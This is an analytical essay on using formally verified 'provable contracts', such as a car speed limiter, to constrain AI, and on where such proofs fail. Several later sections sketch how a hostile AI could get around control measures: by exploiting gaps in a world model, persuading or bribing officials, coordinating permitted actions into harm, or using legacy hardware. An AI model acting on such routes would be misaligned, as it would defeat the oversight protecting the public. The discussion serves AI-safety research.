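Digital signatures are secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard, such as splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers believe they are because many people have tried and failed to solve them, but that is weaker evidence now that AI can try too.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods, but they do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which use newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.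 Both companies plan to move their own systems to such algorithms in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

Three days earlier, the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* had confirmed that AI companies' discoveries affect some cryptography now in use, and likewise reported no "immediate and widespread threat". A weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

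A practical attack on a limiter's signature method would let the attacker sign updates as the manufacturer. A machine-checked proof that the limiter installs only correctly signed software would remain valid, but a correct signature would no longer show that the manufacturer had signed the update. Attestation that relied on the same method would also fail, because a modified limiter could forge the answer of an intact one.

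An AI company can replace its software within months, but a car may be on the road for twenty years and a train for forty. Manufacturers often store the code that checks signatures in permanent memory so that attackers can't alter it, but then the manufacturer can't alter it either. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a warning from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, that equipment bought without quantum-resistant protection may need costly hardware replacement. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The NSA wants sensitive government systems to stop using some methods that are widely used to sign software, although its guidance doesn't say that anyone has broken them.

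Switching once to a newer signature scheme may not be enough. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). No system in use was affected. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) notes that such an attack is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the code against a weakened version of HAWK for a few hours and see that it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice.

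Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. A limiter could require two signatures based on different mathematics, so a forger would have to break both methods. It also needs a way to replace either method. The replacement process gives attackers another target, and whoever may lawfully change the rule would have to control that process too.

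The manufacturer has to send the update that installs a new signature method before anyone can forge the old signature, because the limiter can recognize that update only by its old signature. After that, a technician has to visit each machine or replace the device, and some owners won't have this done. Schneider Electric, which made the controllers that Triton attacked, released a corrected version in June 2018, but almost four years later the FBI warned that older versions were still in use.

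## Who checks that the constraint is present and holds?

Nobody can tell from the outside whether a car contains a working speed limiter. An auditor would have to inspect several things, and a proof checker settles only one of them:

| What the auditor inspects | Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Does the formula mean the same as the traffic law? | Lawyers and engineers have to judge |
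| Proof | Does the limiter's program satisfy the formula if the assumptions hold? | A proof checker decides |
| Evidence for the assumptions | Do worn brakes still deliver 3 m/s² on a wet road? | Tests, plus a judgement about whether they cover enough cases |
| Installed software | Is the program in this car the one in the proof? | Remote attestation compares the fingerprints |
| Log | Did the limiter block the commands it should have blocked? | A program rechecks the arithmetic, and a person checks the recorded limits |

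The log should include the limiter's inputs as well as its decisions, so that a program could recheck millions of entries. Suppose an entry shows that a car was doing 45 km/h, 20 meters from a 30 km/h zone, when the limiter approved the AI's request to accelerate at 2.5 m/s². In the earlier example, the limiter had to refuse that request at any distance under 26.5 meters, so the entry is evidence of a fault.

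It can't tell whether the recorded limit was the legal one. If the log gives 50 where the sign shows 30, as the screen did in the Brussels test, every entry looks correct. Somebody has to compare a random sample of entries with the signs on the road. If $n$ entries contain no error, the highest error rate $p$ that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, follows from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 3/n$$

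An auditor who wants to rule out an error rate above 0.1 percent therefore needs about 3,000 entries without a single mistake.

The number of blocked commands means little without this check. A log with no blocked commands could come from an AI that drives well, or from a limiter whose speed limits are all set 20 km/h too high.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides one main claim into smaller claims until each rests on a piece of evidence, such as a test or a calculation. UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles and similar products first published in 2020, lists the topics a safety case must address. It calls for independent assessment and for measurements after launch that show whether the claims still hold, but it doesn't prescribe a technology or set a pass mark.

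A formal proof can support one of the smaller claims, such as the claim that a car with a speed limiter never exceeds the limit the device has received, provided the proof's assumptions hold. Each assumption then becomes a claim that needs its own evidence.

The proof does not show that the other claims are true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the brakes are weaker than assumed on 1 in 10,000 approaches to a slower zone, and that the car has the wrong speed limit on 1 in 100. The car could then speed on up to 1.01 percent of approaches, even though the proof is correct. Almost all of that risk comes from wrong limits, so the auditor should spend most of the time checking them.

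### What the law requires

None of the main rules for automated vehicles requires a formal proof. They differ in how they treat speed limits and records:

| Rules | Must the car obey speed limits? | What record would there be of speeding? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No safety standard requires it, but regulators can treat speeding as a defect | None, though manufacturers must report certain crashes |
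| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, along with other traffic rules | None, though a recorder stores events such as emergency maneuvers |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems (not yet in force) | The manufacturer's safety case has to cover the whole task of driving | Data recording and monitoring in service |
| California | The manufacturer certifies that the design obeys traffic law, except where safety requires otherwise | Police notices, and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision |
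| Texas | The car must be "capable of" obeying traffic law | Traffic tickets, and a recorder that investigators can read after an incident |

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves a model before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and seek a recall. It is examining the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, according to Claims Journal.

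Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations require approval before sale. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 km/h since an amendment took effect in 2023. A broader regulation for fully driverless cars has not yet completed the formal process, although headlines in June 2026 announced its adoption. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that a UN forum approved identical rules in two votes, under two international agreements.

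Under the first agreement, which dates from 1958, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the parties six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. The draft becomes law unless at least 13 of the 62 parties (more than one-fifth) object, and the earliest this can happen is the end of January 2027. The United States, Canada and China belong instead to the second agreement, under which each country has to put the rules through its own rulemaking process (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

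Sidley, a law firm, describes the draft's approach as "safety assurance" in place of explicit performance figures. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, document a safety case and monitor the cars after launch, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A formal proof could be part of that safety case, but it is unclear how much weight it would carry, because guidance on what counts as evidence was still in draft when the rules passed (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) expected a revised version in September).

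*Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules California adopted in April 2026, requires manufacturers to describe their safety case, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) may show to outside experts. Manufacturers must also regularly report collisions, system failures and stranded vehicles, but not speeding. The rules allow a vehicle to break the law when necessary for safety, but nobody has defined when that is, so the emergency problem from the speed formula remains unsolved.

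Since July 1, police in California who see an automated car break a traffic law can issue a notice to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as dangerous, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The DMV can then ask for the car's speed, the driving system's acceleration and braking commands, the software version and all similar incidents. An auditor of a provable contract would want much the same data. But the DMV gets it this way only if somebody notices the violation, and a car doing 44 mph in a 30 mph zone doesn't stand out when the cars around it are going just as fast.

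Texas requires less. Since May 28, companies that run driverless vehicles commercially have needed an authorization. To get one, they acknowledge a written statement that each vehicle is "capable of operating in compliance" with traffic law. A car that can keep to the speed limit but usually exceeds it would still fit that wording. Police can still ticket the company or the owner. The Texas DMV is unlikely to act unless serious injury has resulted or is likely, according to its *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. If it does act, the company certifies that it has corrected the problem and explains how. The law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, doesn't require anyone else to test the correction.

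### Rolling stops that Tesla had programmed

In October 2020 Tesla sent some of its cars an update that let them roll through certain stop signs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filled in, lists the conditions. The driver had to have enabled the feature, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. Visibility had to be good, with no relevant moving cars and no pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road at the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car stopped if any of these conditions wasn't met.

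These conditions are precise enough to serve as a specification. Even with a valid proof that the software followed them, the car would still have broken the law, because the law requires a complete stop at a stop sign. Anyone who compared the specification with the law could have found this conflict before the update went out.

Instead, the feature was in use for 15 months. NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss it, and the day after the second meeting Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars. The report doesn't explain how NHTSA learned of the feature, and Tesla knew of no crashes caused by it. To remedy the problem, Tesla disabled rolling stops in another update.

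This fix is easy to check because the feature is either on or off, and a car's software version shows which. Regulators already count repaired cars. NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 22V233* (2025), about airbags in some Teslas, records that 6,647 of 7,289 cars had received the remedy. Such a count shows how many cars have the new software, but not whether the software works.

### A vaguer fault and a vaguer fix

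That difference mattered more in Tesla's next recall of its driving software, in February 2023, which covered 362,758 cars. One of the four problems was that the cars might not respond adequately to changes in the posted speed limit, or might not properly account for the driver's own speed setting. NHTSA found the problems during tests for a wider investigation, according to TribLive. autoevolution's *What Is Behind the Massive Tesla FSD Recall* recounts that the investigation had begun in 2021 over a different concern, crashes into emergency vehicles by Teslas using the company's driver assistance.

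NHTSA asked for a recall on January 25, 2023. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to a recall two weeks later. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), Tesla promised an update that would "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers". The report leaves the cause blank and gives no figure for how quickly the car should slow down or how far it may exceed the speed limit. Without such a figure, an outsider can confirm that a car has the update but not that the problem is gone.

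A formal specification would help here even without a proof. If Tesla had promised that the car would be at or below a new speed limit by the time it reached the sign, NHTSA could have repeated its tests and counted the failures.

### School buses and school zones

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in late 2025 because its robotaxis had failed to slow or stop properly for school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board began its own several months later, according to Claims Journal. Much of the evidence came from cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas. In November 2025 the school district reported that the cameras had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem. Waymo announced a software recall the following month.

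The district's cameras tested the fix much better than a count of updated cars would have, because they recorded what the cars did and Waymo did not control the cameras. Most traffic rules have no such independent check. Speed cameras could provide one for speed limits on the roads that have them.

There is less evidence so far against Tesla's robotaxis. On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. On October 9, it opened file DP26010 to decide whether to investigate. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles are affected. It lists no crashes or injuries, and the petitioner's only evidence is links to three videos. NHTSA has not confirmed the allegation.

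Even if all three videos show speeding, they can't show how often it happens, and they may not reveal the cause. The car might not have registered the school limit, might have treated it as not in force at that hour, or might have applied the right limit and exceeded it anyway. A limiter's log with the speed, the position and the limit in use would distinguish the last case from the other two. NHTSA would still need the school's timetable, or a record of its flashing lights, to establish that the lower limit applied.

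### Who may change the rule after the sale?

Tesla introduced the rolling stops with one update and removed them with another. Each update could change the car's behavior overnight, and nobody outside the company had to approve the first one.

California now limits this power somewhat. A manufacturer needs a new approval before it raises a car's maximum speed more than 15 mph above the figure in its permit, or lets the car drive on new types of road. When a traffic law changes, the manufacturer must provide updates by the date the change takes effect. If a customer-owned car doesn't have the updates, even because the owner refused them, the manufacturer must prevent the driving system from operating on public roads. In Texas, the Public Safety Commission can exempt automated vehicles from a particular traffic law if it determines that this won't put the public at risk.

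Rules can change much faster in an emergency. Local officials in California can close an area to automated cars and decide how long the closure lasts. The manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. The state relies on the manufacturer to pass the order on, and the manufacturer can lose its permit if its cars don't comply.

Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts would have a device enforce such procedures. For a speed limit, the car might accept a new value $L_{\text{new}}$ only if

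$$\text{the road's authority signed it} \;\wedge\; L_{\text{new}} \le L_{\max} \;\wedge\; t \ge t_{\text{start}}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the highest limit that state law allows, $t$ is the current time and $t_{\text{start}}$ is when the change takes effect. Engineers could prove that no message signed only by the manufacturer can raise the limit. Under a similar arrangement for stop signs, Tesla could not have redefined stopping as driving at less than 5.6 mph.

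The device can check a signature, but not whether the city council voted before an official used the key. A court may strike down a limit after the cars have accepted it. The meta-contract therefore needs a way to reverse a change, and someone has to decide who controls reversals. The meta-contract also has to cover the case where two authorities claim jurisdiction over the same road.

### Proofs that don't reveal the code

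Manufacturers may not want to show an auditor their software. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method from the 1980s, lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a red ball and a green ball look identical to a color-blind auditor, who holds them behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Someone who sees the colors can always tell whether the balls were swapped, but someone guessing would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. Repeating the test therefore convinces the auditor that the balls differ without revealing which is red.

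For a speed limiter, the manufacturer would publish a fingerprint $h$ of its program and the specification $\varphi$, and keep the program $c$ and its formal proof $\pi$ secret. It would then prove in zero knowledge that

$$\exists\, c, \pi: \quad H(c) = h \;\wedge\; \text{Check}(c, \varphi, \pi) = \text{accept}$$

$H$ calculates the fingerprint, and $\text{Check}$ is the proof checker. The auditor learns that some program with this fingerprint has a valid proof, and attestation can then show that a particular car runs it. Cryptographers have done this for some theorems in Lean, although it takes far more computation than ordinary proof checking. The specification and the assumptions have to stay public because people need to judge them.

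A limiter's program is so short that publishing it would probably be simpler. The method could be more useful for logs, which reveal where people have been. A robotaxi company could publish a fingerprint of a day's log and prove that the measured speed never exceeded the recorded limit minus the error margin, without disclosing any trips. The auditor would still need to see some entries in full to check that the recorded limits matched the legal ones.

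## Would provable contracts hold against a far more capable AI?

A speed limiter doesn't get weaker when the AI driving the car gets smarter, because its proof covers every request that any AI could send. Tegmark and Omohundro start from this strength and argue that provable safety is the only way to control AGI:

1. However intelligent an AI is, it can't prove a false statement or do something physically impossible.
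2. If a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
4. Humanity therefore needs technology whose safety has a proof.

### Does a missing proof mean a way in?

A correct proof checker rejects invalid proofs, but a valid proof can still have a false conclusion if one of its assumptions is false. In the first example of the car on the hill, every step of the proof was correct, but the car still broke the limit. A capable AI would not need to get an invalid proof past the checker if it could steer the car onto a road where an assumption fails.

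Tegmark and Omohundro base the claim about missing proofs on Gödel's completeness theorem. For a set of axioms $T$ and a statement $P$ in ordinary first-order logic:

$$\text{if } P \text{ is true in every model of } T, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

A "model" here is any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. So if $T$ doesn't prove $P$, there is some model in which $P$ is false, but that model need not match the actual car. Suppose the axioms state that the brakes slow the car, without giving a minimum force. Then nobody can prove from them that the car slows from 50 to 30 km/h within 21 meters, because they also fit a car with weak brakes. The actual car may have excellent brakes and do this every time. The proof is missing because the axioms leave out the minimum force, so its absence doesn't mean the car is dangerous.

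The argument works better for a computer, which has a finite number of states. Given a complete description, one could in principle follow the computer from every permitted starting state and check whether it ever reaches a forbidden one. If it never does, the record of that search is a proof. But a single kilobyte of memory has about $10^{2466}$ possible states, so the full search is infeasible and a proof would need a shorter argument. In practice, engineers know only that nobody has found a proof, which is much weaker than knowing that none exists. The description would also have to include everything connected to the computer, which for a car means the road, the weather and other drivers.

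A way to violate a property may also be too hard to find. Anyone could open a lock with a 256-bit digital key by guessing the key, but trying every possible key at a trillion per second would take more than $10^{57}$ years. Provable contracts rely on such keys, and nobody has proved that there is no faster way to find them, so the argument, read strictly, would rule out Tegmark and Omohundro's own secure hardware.

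A capable attacker looks for the rare cases that ordinary testing misses. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months. Formal proofs have a better record. According to ARIA, formally verified components in HACMS, a US military research programme, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a piloted helicopter. These components included the seL4 operating-system kernel.

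Even so, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into verified systems through the physics of the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighboring rows flip. A proof about the software normally depends on memory keeping what the program stored, but a real chip stores bits as tiny electric charges that can leak.

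If a guarantee means a mathematical proof, then almost by definition only proofs can provide one. This doesn't mean that a proof about a model guarantees anything about a device, or that other precautions are useless. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, write more cautiously that their proof-based approach "may not be the only route" to such guarantees, and they recommend using several kinds of protection at once.

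### Mars landers and bridges

Critics of the approach often compare it with current uses of formal methods. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check its onboard software for internal flaws, but not to prove anything about the Martian atmosphere or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would leave most of the risk in place. The critics expect AI safety proofs to give strong results about code but only rough ones about the physical world.

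The more complex a system is, the harder it is to simulate. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Simulating a body would require data on its starting state as well as good equations, and mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Even after something has been proved about a machine, somebody still has to inspect the physical machine to confirm that it matches the one in the proof.

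Tegmark and Omohundro invited this criticism by proposing biochemical design AI that produces only designs "provably safe for humans". Their defenders point to narrower proposals, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This is much more realistic because the machine can check each order against a list without simulating a human body, but the guarantee covers only what is on the list.

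Advocates also reply that a useful proof doesn't have to start from the physics of atoms. Engineers build reliable bridges from tables of material strengths and design rules whose limits they know. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. An AI could supply a bridge design with a Lean proof that it follows all the design rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI.

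This is a good answer to the claim that approximate models are worthless, but a poor one to the threat of a hostile AI. The rules work partly because the human engineers who use them want the bridge to stand. An AI that wanted it to fall could follow every rule and search for a weakness that the rules overlook. Advocates accept that current engineering standards would not withstand this and want much stricter ones. But proving that no design permitted by the new rules can fall would again require an accurate model of everything that could bring a bridge down.

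Nobody can prove that a ship's generators will never fail. In March 2024, a container ship lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and the collapse killed six people. Advocates of provable contracts concede that proofs can't prevent physical failures, so they aim to put a limit on the probability of failure and on the damage. That goal is sensible, but much weaker than making a violation "provably physically impossible".

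### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one method among several, but in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* he argues that advocates claim too much for it. He thinks proving an AI safe relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

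Dalrymple and colleagues had already considered a similar objection. They argue that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that writing those beliefs down in a world model at least lets others challenge them. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weak because a safety proof has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works and can adjust it along the way.

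Moving the problem helps when the new problem is easier to check. Nobody can tell from a large neural network's billions of numbers whether it will ever make a car speed. With a limiter, the question becomes whether the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s², which a mechanic can measure. For a new molecule, the world model is a model of human biology, so moving the problem there achieves little. Hatfield-Dodds thinks it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology to prove that DNA is safe for humans.

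He also considers large neural networks far too big to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree, which is why they want AI to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code with a proof. They admit that this may require AGI, and some researchers think that would be too late. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code would match the network on the tasks networks do best. A guard between the AI and the actuators avoids this dispute because nobody has to understand or replace the network.

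### Degrees of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues call their family of methods "guaranteed safe AI", but the guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. It can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation. They grade each of the three components on a scale. The speed limiter's placement on these scales, given below, does not come from their paper.

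| Component | Bottom of the scale | Car speed limiter | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None | About 3: a model of cause and effect that experts have checked | No model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: written by hand for one limited property | Everything that humans might want, in every situation |
| Verifier (0–10) | No numerical guarantee | 9 or 10: a proof | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

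The limiter already rates near the top for proof, so a better proof wouldn't make it much safer. A better model of the brakes might, because the limiter rates only in the middle for everything else.

The paper also gives a simple formula for how an unreliable world model weakens a proof. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ in each step, a property that someone has proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

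$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Suppose a limiter makes a decision every half second and its model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each time. The guaranteed probability that the car never speeds is 99.3 percent over an hour, or 7,200 decisions, but only 49 percent over 100 hours. The car may do much better than this, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to speeding. One remedy in the paper is to approve an AI for a limited time and then verify it again.

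A hostile AI makes this worse because it can seek out the model's errors. If the model is wrong about one road in a thousand, an AI trying to speed can choose that road. An average error rate from ordinary driving then offers no protection, so engineers need a worst case, such as the steepest slope anywhere the car can go. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar method for people, in which the model allows a set of behaviors rather than predicting one, and the proof has to cover them all. This requires more caution, as in the dispute over safe following distances.

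### Proofs have become easier to find

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: discover an algorithm, write the specification, write the code, and prove that the code meets the specification. They called writing the code and proving it correct the "really hard" steps. They wanted humans to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. The best result they could cite was a system that proved 82.6 percent of Metamath theorems, which people had already proved.

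Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast about theorem proving has held up very well, as AI has since solved well-known open problems. In November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). One solution is an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron, and Lean has checked that proof. The same month, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open question about the limits of quantum computers. That proof has also passed Lean, and human experts have worked through it, as Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis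 Conjecture proved!* (2026).

But mathematicians had stated these problems precisely long before any AI solved them. Nobody has stated "suit your speed to the conditions" that precisely. Proving also has an advantage as a task for AI, because a proof checker can check every attempt immediately. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple notes that this feedback is much harder to game than ordinary software tests, since a proof has to cover all cases. No such automatic check exists for whether a formula means what a legislator meant.

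There is much less evidence on AI-written specifications. In the German traffic-law test described earlier, GPT-4.1 got a quarter of the rules wrong even with the best method. Current models would probably do better, but even if they got 99 percent of the rules right, somebody would still have to find the wrong ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI look for cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. Suppose one version of a school-zone rule lowers the speed limit when a child is within 10 meters of the road, and another does so when a child is within 20. The AI could describe a child standing 15 meters away and ask a person whether the lower speed limit should apply. This exposes differences between the two versions, but not mistakes they share.

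The bottleneck for world models is physical testing. AI can propose equations and analyze data, but someone still has to brake real cars on wet roads to measure how the brakes perform. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise treats the match between the verified model and the implemented system as a main test of formal evidence. In the revised plan for its Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA similarly argues that as proofs become easier to produce, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so it is funding tools that help people write and audit them.

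### How Britain's programme changed course

Dalrymple's original plan for the programme was broader. ARIA wanted to use the most advanced AI to help build a "gatekeeper" for other AI. Some models would help experts describe the relevant part of the world, others would search for proofs, and a training process would produce a controller simple enough to verify. ARIA hoped to demonstrate this in at least one narrow area, such as balancing a power grid.

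The larger aim was to persuade the world to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with numerical safety guarantees. Dalrymple thought countries might agree to this if the research took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI during that time.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple said every new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to fund, and that ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants anyway.

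ARIA later dropped another second phase, a call for applications in physical systems, saying that the speed of AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper is much less useful if people can get equally powerful AI without one. Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple, who became an adviser. ARIA said the first applications would probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

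According to the revised plan of May 2026, a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. The £18 million went to tools for producing and checking proofs with AI. In its current cybersecurity call, ARIA offers to fund teams that build verified software in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks it.

None of these documents reports that the gatekeeper idea failed a test. ARIA changed course because AI advanced faster than planned. But its new goal of protecting a computer from an AI is much narrower than controlling everything the AI does. The programme has also moved toward systems that are comparatively easy to model. ARIA cites urgency and quicker feedback as its reasons, and still hopes to reach energy and transport later. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, which leaves little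 time to find out whether a gatekeeper could restrain a highly capable AI in charge of physical machines.

### Harm within the rules

A contract on physical actions restricts machines but doesn't restrict people. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AGI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail humans, and they want contracts that prevent any small group from causing a catastrophe. That would help, because corrupting ten officials is harder than corrupting one. But an AI that persuades a city council to raise a speed limit from 50 to 80 km/h hasn't broken the contract, because the council signs the new limit and the limiter correctly accepts it. Tegmark and Omohundro also want to keep large numbers of bots out of the media by requiring proof that a user is human, but a human could still post what an AI wrote.

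Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. If 500 robotaxis all drive to the same hospital at once, ambulances can't get through, even if every car stays within the speed limit and keeps its contract. A further contract could cap the number of robotaxis per street, but someone has to think of it first, and the device that enforces it needs the location of every car. If two companies each have a cap, an AI that controls both fleets could respect both caps and still block the street.

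The same problem exists in software. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server. To rule this out, a proof would have to cover the code of every server the program could contact. A specification that forbids harm in general would cover all these cases, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally.

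Finally, a contract constrains only the machines that have one. Tegmark and Omohundro call for global standards under which powerful hardware would run only code with a proof of compliance. But computers, drones and cars built before such standards would remain in use for years, and an AI could use them to get around the rules.
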